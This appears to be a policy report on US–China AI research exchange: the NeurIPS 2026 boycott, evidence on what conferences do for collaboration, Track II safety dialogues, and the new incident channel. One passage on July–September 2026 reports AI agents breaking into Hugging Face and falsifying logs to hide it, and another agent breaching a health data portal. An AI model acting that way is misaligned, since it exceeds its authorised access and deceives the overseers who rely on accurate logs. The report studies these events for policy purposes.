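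Neither figure is good evidence against a boycott. Workshop proposals come from small groups of organisers worldwide, and the conference could fill its halls without the Chinese authors who stayed at home. Total submissions would not settle the question either, since they had already grown from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, and growth that fast could hide a fall in Chinese papers.

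A better test would compare the Chinese share of authors with the expected share. In the Carnegie Endowment's samples, the share of authors working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, or almost five percentage points a year. If that trend had continued, the share in 2026 would have been about 46%. An unchanged share of 41% would therefore mean that the conference had lost about a tenth of its expected Chinese authors, because of the boycott or some other cause. Sydney is also easier to reach from China than San Diego, so one might expect an even higher share without the dispute.

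Attendance matters more at NeurIPS than at most conferences because authors must present accepted papers in person. An online-only ticket is not enough, and the organisers can withdraw a paper's acceptance if nobody comes to present it. Authors with a serious reason may send someone else, so a Chinese engineer who cannot get exit approval could keep the paper on the programme by sending a colleague.

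In the weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how the conferences could become more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of them. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on social media that Chinese researchers could not always tie their fate to other people's rules.

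China now has enough good AI research to fill a leading conference. The Wire China cites an analysis showing that China overtook the United States in papers at NeurIPS in 2025, and that Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. At ACM, authors in China led 40% of the articles published that year, about double the 2020 level. If more of this work moved to Chinese conferences that published in English, foreigners could still read it online, but informal contact would depend on foreign researchers being willing and free to travel to China.

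### Two earlier exclusions

IEEE had made a similar mistake in 2019. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, and within days IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Huawei employees could still submit papers and attend conferences. IEEE probably treated reviewers differently because they read unpublished manuscripts, and the Entity List restricts the transfer of some technology that is not yet public.

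The China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society, and Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the limits on 2 June, a few days after they became public, saying the Commerce Department had clarified that Huawei employees could take part in peer review. The Star attributes the reversal to opposition from Chinese academics. Both probably mattered, since the protests gave IEEE a reason to ask the department quickly and its answer made it safe to lift the limits.

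The other precedent dates from 2013, when NASA's Ames Research Center in California was due to host a conference on the Kepler space telescope, which searched for planets around other stars. The organisers cited the law now known as the Wolf Amendment and turned away Chinese citizens, including people who already worked at American universities. Several American astronomers said they would boycott the meeting.

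Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, then wrote to NASA that it had misread his law, which did not bar individual Chinese scientists from a conference. NASA had separately limited visits to its sites by citizens of China and some other countries for security reasons, and staff at Ames seem to have confused the two rules. NASA reversed the decision in October, shortly before the conference, and let the scientists it had rejected reapply.

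NASA, IEEE and NeurIPS all excluded more people than the law required, and each reversed course once somebody checked the rules. Conference organisers risk much more by breaking a sanctions rule than by turning away a few lawful papers, so they are likely to be overcautious. Government agencies could prevent much of this by publishing plain guidance on what each list means for reviewing, publishing and attending. The guidance would not weaken any protection the American security agencies had intended, because the people affected were already free to take part.

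The 2026 dispute did lasting damage even though the rule was quickly reversed. Chinese institutions had more power to retaliate than in 2013 because the conference now depended on Chinese papers. The mistake also confirmed some of these institutions' belief that an American organisation could exclude them with a few days' notice.

### What a cancelled conference cost

The benefits of attending a conference are hard to measure because people who attend differ from those who stay at home. Attendees may be more ambitious or already have more contacts, and would have found new co-authors anyway. Economists used a storm in 2012 to get around this problem.

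The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans about two days before it was due to open on 30 August, as Hurricane Isaac approached. The association had already published the programme, so researchers could identify who would have attended. The storm was unrelated to these people's talent or contacts.

Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used records on about 17,500 academics to see how often people on the programme later wrote papers together. Like Jia and colleagues in their study of the NIH investigations, they used a difference-in-differences design, this time with a similar conference that went ahead as the comparison:

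effect of cancelling = (rate for the cancelled year − rate for earlier years) − (the same difference at the other conference)

In the study, the cancellation made people 16% less likely to co-author a paper with another participant. For every 100 people who would have found a co-author among the participants if the conference had gone ahead, 84 still did.

In a companion study, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2014), Leon and McQuillin found that papers presented at a conference got 17 to 26 more downloads over the next 15 months than they would have otherwise. The gain was larger for people early in their careers and at less prestigious universities.

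This second result is especially relevant to AI because it concerns papers that anyone could download. AI researchers post far more papers online than anyone can read, so a paper can be freely available and still go unnoticed. Researchers choose what to read partly by whose name is on it, so a talk or a conversation is likely to matter most for a Chinese doctoral student whose work on AI safety is unknown abroad.

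The 16% figure is harder to apply to contact between American and Chinese researchers. Most of the political scientists worked in the same country and could meet elsewhere a few months later. AI researchers who can rarely visit each other may have only one conference a year at which to meet, so losing it would do more harm. However, many American scientists now avoid Chinese co-authors, and a good conversation will not change that if their funding is at risk. The first difference would make the effect of a lost conference larger and the second would make it smaller, but nobody has measured which matters more.

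The cancellation also kept everybody away, while a sanctions rule or boycott removes only some participants. Those who still attend can meet each other, and may even form more partnerships among themselves. The total number of new collaborations could stay the same even if those between China and the West disappeared. Measuring the NeurIPS dispute's effect on collaboration therefore requires counting papers coauthored between particular groups of countries.

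### Why a small meeting may do more than a large one

A randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School gives a better idea of how meeting leads to joint work. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) took researchers who were interested in applying for a grant and randomly assigned them to different 90-minute sessions, where people described their ideas to each other. They then compared pairs who had been in the same session with pairs who had not.

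Being in the same session raised the chance that two people applied for the grant together by 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. The chance for any one pair remained tiny, but a session with twenty Chinese and twenty Western researchers contains 400 Chinese-Western pairs. If each pair's chance rose by 0.12 percentage points, there would be about one extra joint application for every two such sessions.

These were medical researchers at one university, and they had money on offer, so the figure for AI safety could be much lower. It could also be higher, because people at a small safety workshop have more in common, and the effect at Harvard was larger between people in the same specialism. The calculation still suggests that a 40-person workshop on a shared problem may lead to more contact than several days at NeurIPS, where two researchers with the same interest may never meet among tens of thousands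 of people.

Large conferences also let people approach strangers and companies without an invitation. At NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was a leading sponsor and had a recruiting booth. A KrASIA reporter met a University of Toronto student there who had come to learn about the company's work on AI for science. The student could have read ByteDance's papers at home, but the booth was a chance to ask which problems the company was working on, even if a recruiter's answers are also advertising.

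Video calls can replace part of a lost conference. Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, randomly assigned pairs to work together in person or by video. The pairs on video came up with fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing which to pursue. Engineers at a company with offices in several countries also came up with fewer creative ideas by video. This suggests that researchers who already have a joint project can continue it online fairly well, but are less likely to think of one there. In-person meetings would then be worth more early in a collaboration than late in it.

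None of these experiments measured whether people who have met warn each other sooner about a dangerous model. Counts of joint papers and grant applications don't capture this benefit, because people who warn each other may never write anything together.

### When the break lasted for years

A split between two scientific communities that lasts for years does far more harm than a single cancelled meeting. The best-studied example began with the First World War. From 1914 the war interrupted the post, so journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all. In 1919, scientists from the victorious countries founded a new international research council that excluded Germany and its former allies. For several years, German scientists could not attend many international conferences. The council lifted its ban in 1926.

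*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) linked lists of university scientists to records of their papers and the work they cited. After 1914, scientists cited recent research from abroad less often. The titles of papers from the two sides in the war also became less alike, which suggests that their scientists were moving towards different problems or different language.

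To find out whether this harmed research, the authors compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign work before the war with scientists who had relied on the best work from their own country. They defined the best work as the most-cited 1% of papers. This comparison sets aside losses that affected both groups alike, such as shortages of money and staff. It can't remove every effect of the war, because some fields may have lost more people to the fighting or to military research.

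The scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and did less of the research that later earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The fall was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

The comparison with AI is weak because an AI researcher in Beijing can read a Californian paper on the day it appears, while a physicist in Berlin in 1916 could not read a new British one. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before review, and it publishes the reviews of accepted papers afterwards. Neither the rule of March 2026 nor the boycott stopped anyone from reading them. Because the war cut off journals and personal contact at the same time, the study cannot show how much of the damage came from missing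 conferences. Its results are probably an upper limit on the harm a boycott could do to a field that shares its papers freely.

That reassurance applies only to published research. Much of the work on the most capable models stays inside companies, including some of their methods for finding dangerous behaviour. For that work, a foreign researcher's position is closer to that of the physicist in Berlin, because there is no paper to download. Researchers could share a little of it in conversation at conferences, within the limits that companies and governments set. If the leading laboratories in both countries publish less, losing a conference will matter more than it does now, even if every paper it would have accepted is still available online.

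## Unofficial dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists

Some Chinese and Western AI scientists also meet in Track II dialogues, where they discuss the dangers of AI and write recommendations for governments. They attend by invitation and submit no papers, so a dispute like the one over NeurIPS need not stop them from meeting. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023. The American and Chinese governments have since held talks, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The scientists had asked for something similar, but the evidence that they influenced the governments is much weaker than it is for the Cold War talks on missile defence.

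### How a dialogue runs

A private organisation usually convenes the talks, chooses the subject and raises the money. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, convenes IDAIS with local partners. An older series on AI and international security brings together the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund it, according to Li Yaqi's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Private money protects such talks from government budget cuts like those that shrank exchanges between the American and Soviet academies. But it makes them depend on a few donors, most of whom already believe in AI safety as a cause.

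Conveners look for people with scientific standing and some access to officials. Four scientists founded IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Track II talks often follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was present. An expert can then try out an idea without committing a government or an employer to it. IDAIS relaxes this secrecy by publishing the names of people who sign its statements. Its discussions remain private, so outsiders can rarely check a later claim that something said there changed a government's position.

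Participants at the London meeting in April 2026 drafted and signed a joint statement within three days, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded. A statement that everyone has to sign tends to leave out whatever one side strongly opposes. If the statement omits a subject, the participants may have disagreed about it or run out of time.

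The participants then have to get the result to officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership and advise senior officials. In the United States, participants mostly rely on publishing, private briefings and colleagues who take government jobs. Li proposes formal briefings for Congress and designated contacts at the bodies that set technical standards, which suggests that neither is routine now.

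### What the five IDAIS meetings asked for

| Meeting | Some of the participants | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Global action on safety research and rules, with about a third of AI research budgets going to safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Hinton | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, independent research on verification |
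| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, research on systems that are safe by design |
| Royal Society, London, 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Yao has been the most consistent Chinese participant. He signed the first three statements, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and then attended the meetings in Shanghai and London. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes Hinton and Yao as leading the Shanghai meeting, which was about AI systems that do not do what their developers intend.

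The red lines agreed in Beijing covered systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about whether they can do any of these. Later that year, a Fudan University team tested whether models could copy themselves and used the term "red line" in the title of its paper. Scientists had worried about self-copying before the meeting, so the shared term is only weak evidence that the Beijing statement influenced the team's research.

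In Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement, asking states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund ways of checking other countries' safety claims (IDAIS, 2024). Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists also wanted an international body to coordinate this work, and suggested that countries could refuse market access to developers who ignored the common standards.

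The London statement is the most concrete. The signatories predicted that people or groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability levels at which a company must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay the release. They wanted a legal agreement to back this up. They also proposed giving defenders of hospitals, power grids and similar systems early access to new models so they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Finally, the signatories wanted companies that make genetic material to order to screen every request for dangerous sequences.

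The signatories chose a relatively easy subject for a joint text. Neither government wants terrorists to have these capabilities, and the signatories did not have to accuse either state of hacking the other. The agreement is useful, but it gives little indication of whether the same people could agree on limits for their own governments.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held twelve rounds of talks since October 2019, with nearly 40 experts taking part. The talks continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Their main publication is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, which gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

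The London statement shows why a glossary may be worth compiling. In English, the scientists wrote that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That discrepancy is probably a mistake, but the two versions also define "non-state actors" differently. The English definition covers non-governmental groups with the intent and ability to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers people acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. If an incident agreement had the same mismatch, each side could honestly believe that the other had broken it.

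Li considers the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on the subject, but says there is no mechanism for passing its definitions to NIST, the American standards agency. Only the participants know how much else the talks have achieved. In a commentary on the Tsinghua centre's website, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures among the subjects of recent Track II talks. Xiao reports from personal observation that many experts on both sides share the same worries. This is useful testimony, but people who accept invitations to such talks are more likely than others to have those worries already.

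### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its founders describe it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Its Chinese name literally means the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which is closer to how it works. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under China's industry ministry. The association's listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua.

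Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and studied hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports to find out what the association did. In mid-2025 they concluded that it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem equipped to test advanced models itself. Some of its members run tests, including on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work is sometimes unclear.

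The association gives foreign scientists one place to contact several important Chinese institutions. Its leading figures include Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. They say the government supports the association. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. A foreign partner therefore cannot assume that a promise from CnAISDA binds any Chinese ministry or company.

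### The governments' own talks

President Biden and President Xi authorised official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about uncontrollable AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

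Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A country could still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

The two governments do not appear to have held another dedicated round of AI talks until 2026. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. American officials then said they wanted a channel with China for AI, like those they already had in other sensitive fields.

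On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a hotline for AI security incidents and that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months (Phoenix TV, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

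Trump and Xi confirmed the incident channel and a continuing dialogue at their Washington summit that week and set the next exchange for November, but they left most of the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary linked to Chinese state media, cites someone involved in the negotiations as saying that officials wanted to use the November round to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries.

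The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also gave a narrower version, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. That version would allow a drone to choose its own target once a commander had approved the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention weapons.

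No public report appears to confirm whether officials held, postponed or cancelled their own follow-up meeting. On 21 November United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November, but it did not name a source for the date. A commentary in Caixin three days later also treated the meeting as still to come. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was a follow-up of a kind, but it could not have settled the technical questions about the incident channel.

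### Where influence is documented and where it is only claimed

The clearest documented effect of international contact is the creation of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues trace it to Chinese scientists who had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, then joined international meetings and statements, and used the standing this gave them to build an institution at home. Much of this contact happened at official events such as the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, so Track II talks deserve only part of the credit. Singer and colleagues also suggest that a speech by Xi may reflect the group's thinking. By mid-2025, however, the association had not brought about strict safety testing of Chinese models.

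The link to the 2024 nuclear statement is weaker. Experts had discussed military AI at Brookings and Tsinghua for five years, and some of them knew officials well. But the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same, so the idea could have reached Beijing without the dialogue. Crediting the experts would require a dated briefing or draft showing that their work changed what one of the governments was willing to say.

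The incident channel resembles what the scientists requested in Venice and London. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos had revived their interest in a channel. The London scientists were probably reacting to the same advance, because they warned that AI could now find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The scientists and officials may simply have drawn similar conclusions from the same news.

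Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to core Track II participants for its commentary on the November agenda. This suggests that people close to Chinese state media consult them, but not that negotiators adopted their proposals. The experts' contacts may also be with the wrong officials. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry in October when the new dialogue would first meet, its spokesperson referred him to the department in charge, according to the news site Wallstreetcn. Fu Ying and the Tsinghua centre have close ties to Chinese diplomacy, but finance and trade officials are running these talks.

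### The incidents of July to September 2026

Events that summer gave both governments examples of what an incident channel might be used for. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

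It is not publicly known whether any Chinese or American scientist used an unofficial channel to ask about these incidents or warn a colleague. Private messages rarely become public, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody did. The new official channel could not have helped with the July attack because the governments did not agree to create it until September.

The London statement did not fully cover this kind of accident. It focused on criminals and terrorists who misuse AI and mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a future risk. The 2024 Beijing red lines fit better because they included both autonomous cyberattacks by AI systems and systems that deceive their makers. The scientists had identified the danger, but their statement did not require anyone to report it when it happened.

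Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked what would happen if an American company's AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems. It is unclear how Washington would persuade Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. Xiao had similarly warned in May that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile intent. Scientists who know each other could help explain what went wrong, but a Chinese official would still need evidence independent of the American company and its associates.

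Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. He suggested that existing safety institutes could supply the staff. This would be harder for CnAISDA if it still has no testing capacity of its own, though Shanghai AI Laboratory or another member might do the analysis.

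### Doubts about the dialogues, and the replies

Critics question whether the delegates have enough influence. Li writes that in Washington, safety researchers with foundation money attend the dialogues, while analysts at think tanks focused on security and competition brief Congress and the administration, and the two groups rarely mix. Li also defends IDAIS, arguing that its participants advise their governments. Both points can be true, because participants may have more influence in Beijing than in Washington. Xue advises the State Council and Fu is a former vice foreign minister, but Li gives no example of an IDAIS participant with comparable access to the Trump administration.

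Western researchers have the opposite worry, that some Chinese delegates may be so close to the state that they can only repeat its position. The industry ministry's research bodies belong to CnAISDA, and a foreign co-author may be unable to tell whether a colleague is giving a personal view. Defenders of the dialogues can reply that this closeness also makes a delegate useful, as it did with the Soviet delegates in the 1960s.

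One test of the delegates' independence is whether they sign anything inconvenient at home. In London the signatories wrote that delaying a release is particularly important for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall afterwards. Chinese companies depend heavily on such models to win users abroad, so this position may have been awkward for Yao and Zhang. Their signatures are some evidence that the Chinese participants were not just promoting national interests, but the evidence is not conclusive because Chinese leaders may also have had security reasons to accept delays.

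Critics also complain that the statements achieve nothing. Two years after the Venice scientists proposed an international body and common rules, officials were still planning to discuss what counts as a major risk. Xiao replies that these exchanges reduce misunderstanding, even if they don't attract headlines, and Li argues that they preserve shared knowledge and personal ties for when political conditions improve. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly say that regular contact should be established before an emergency.

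This defence has some merit. Between the failed Geneva talks and the New York meeting of September 2026, IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London while the governments had no regular AI dialogue. But organisers can easily claim success at "reducing misunderstanding" because nobody measures it. They could make the claim easier to check without naming speakers. For example, they could ask participants before and after a meeting what they think the other side's safety practices are, and later compare the answers with what companies disclose.

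The most political objection is that one side could use safety talks to slow the other down. Sullivan's remark about a trap describes Beijing's suspicion that the United States would do this. Some Americans suspect China of the same, and the Chinese delegation gave them a reason when it turned to export controls in Geneva. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

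So far, neither government seems to have held back because of the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The scientists' proposals do ask for delays, but the London proposal would apply to any model above an agreed level of capability, whichever country built it. Chinese or American officials could accept that in principle and still fear that the other side would cheat, so the Venice scientists wanted research on verification.

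### How travel and funding rules affect the talks

IDAIS has never met in the United States, so its Chinese participants have not needed American visas to attend. Yao and Zhang were still able to travel to London in April 2026, but the exit-approval rules reported in May may prevent engineers from companies such as DeepSeek from attending later meetings abroad.

American funding bans do not directly stop dialogues funded by private foundations, even when a participant, such as Tsinghua CISS, is on the Section 1286 list. But a professor who met someone from CISS at one could not use a Pentagon grant for a joint study that resulted. The Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in March 2026, four months before Fudan was added to the list. The forum could probably still hold such a meeting, but an American academic with defence funding would now have more reason to decline the invitation.

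The National Science Foundation's October draft protects open exchanges, but the protection may not cover closed meetings under the Chatham House Rule. A university lawyer could therefore reasonably hesitate to let a researcher charge travel to one to an NSF grant. The agency could remove the doubt by stating that the protection covers confidential talks on safety, as long as nobody uses the grant for joint research with a listed institution.

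## Joint technical work on AI safety and the risk of leaking capabilities

Some of the scientists who attend these dialogues have also written technical documents on AI safety with colleagues from the rival country. Most of these documents review evidence or list research priorities, and joint experiments are much rarer. Critics worry that closer collaboration would teach a rival to build more capable AI as well as safer AI. The danger depends largely on the research topic, which most current restrictions ignore.

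### What Chinese and American scientists have written together

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore alongside the ICLR conference and agreed on a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, helped plan the meeting. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

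The contributors divided technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", where developers gain by sharing results even with competitors, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Their examples included verification methods, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations.

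A second meeting followed on 18–19 May 2026, less than two months after the NeurIPS dispute. People from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who worked on the study of models that copy themselves, also contributed. The document adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop, and gives more weight to open-weight models and to models that can detect when they are being tested.

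Neither the American nor the Chinese government endorsed these agendas. Singapore's government organised the meetings, and the 2025 contributors took part as individuals. The 2026 contributor list includes two researchers from an academy under China's industry ministry and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but names no US federal agency.

Governments are more closely involved in the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an expert panel for the first edition, chaired by Bengio (2025). China chose Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States chose Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists 29 countries on the panel,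 including China but not the United States. Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why.

American scientists still wrote much of the 2026 edition. The writing group also included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Andrew Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. The companies that reviewed it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese companies.

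Journalists often describe the report as "backed" by some 30 countries, which overstates the governments' commitment. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations. Taking part put no limits on a country's own AI, so China, which nominated an expert, is no more bound by the report than the United States, which stayed out. The US absence probably matters more for later talks, because negotiators can't point to a summary of the evidence that officials from both countries helped to check. The UN now has its own scientific panel. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

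In November 2026 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led another joint report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. It called for safety tests with results that can be compared across countries, and for ways to check whether developers keep their promises. The report was more a Chinese and European product than a Chinese and American one. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Baidu contributed, but no American AI developer did, and the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions.

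### Why joint experiments are rarer

Agreeing on research priorities requires much less trust than running an experiment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from "collaboration", in which they do the work jointly. The Singapore agendas are mainly coordination, since the contributors agreed on what to study and then went back to separate laboratories.

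In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents the exercise as a demonstration that competitors can work together on safety. No American and Chinese developers are publicly known to have done the same. The American and British safety institutes have also tested models together, but they belong to allied governments.

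Individual American and Chinese scientists do write AI safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues cite data showing that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and held that position through 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, American researchers wrote a large majority of their safety papers without any foreign co-author. US–China safety research therefore existed before the recent funding bans, but the data end too early to show how much of it the bans have stopped. Bucknall and colleagues' paper on cooperation between rivals has 22 authors, none at a Chinese institution.

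### The argument that safety research leaks capabilities

The main objection to closer technical work appears in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some safety methods also make AI systems more useful.
2. People use more reliable systems sooner, and for more important tasks.
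3. A rival's military may be among those users.
4. Helping a rival with safety can therefore make it more powerful, or even increase the total danger.

RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which might encourage a driver to go faster. American officials decided against sharing permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with Pakistan partly because they similarly worried that better control might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

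Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of a safety method that makes AI more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model that gives every answer a score. A common version assumes that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. The developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly. They can use this training to discourage dangerous answers, but nothing in the formula depends on what the raters value. RAND notes that the method would work equally well for liberal values or Communist Party ideology. The training also makes models better at ordinary tasks. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to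 those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Other safety work has a looser connection to capabilities. Developers could train a model on a test of hacking ability, because the test gives them tasks and a way to score the results. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. For example, Stanford researchers designed one, H3, with the help of tests based on a copying mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described. RAND points out that greater efficiency particularly helps developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls. In contrast, a common definition of an "AI incident" would not improve anyone's model.

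The 2026 Singapore Consensus provides some support for the claim that reliable systems spread faster. It says that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents have become a barrier to adoption. This is hard to reconcile with its other claim, that sharing safety research brings little or no competitive disadvantage. If doubts are holding back sales, a company that learns how to remove them gains customers. It could lose much of that advantage by sharing a method that makes agents dependable, though it may lose little by sharing incident reports.

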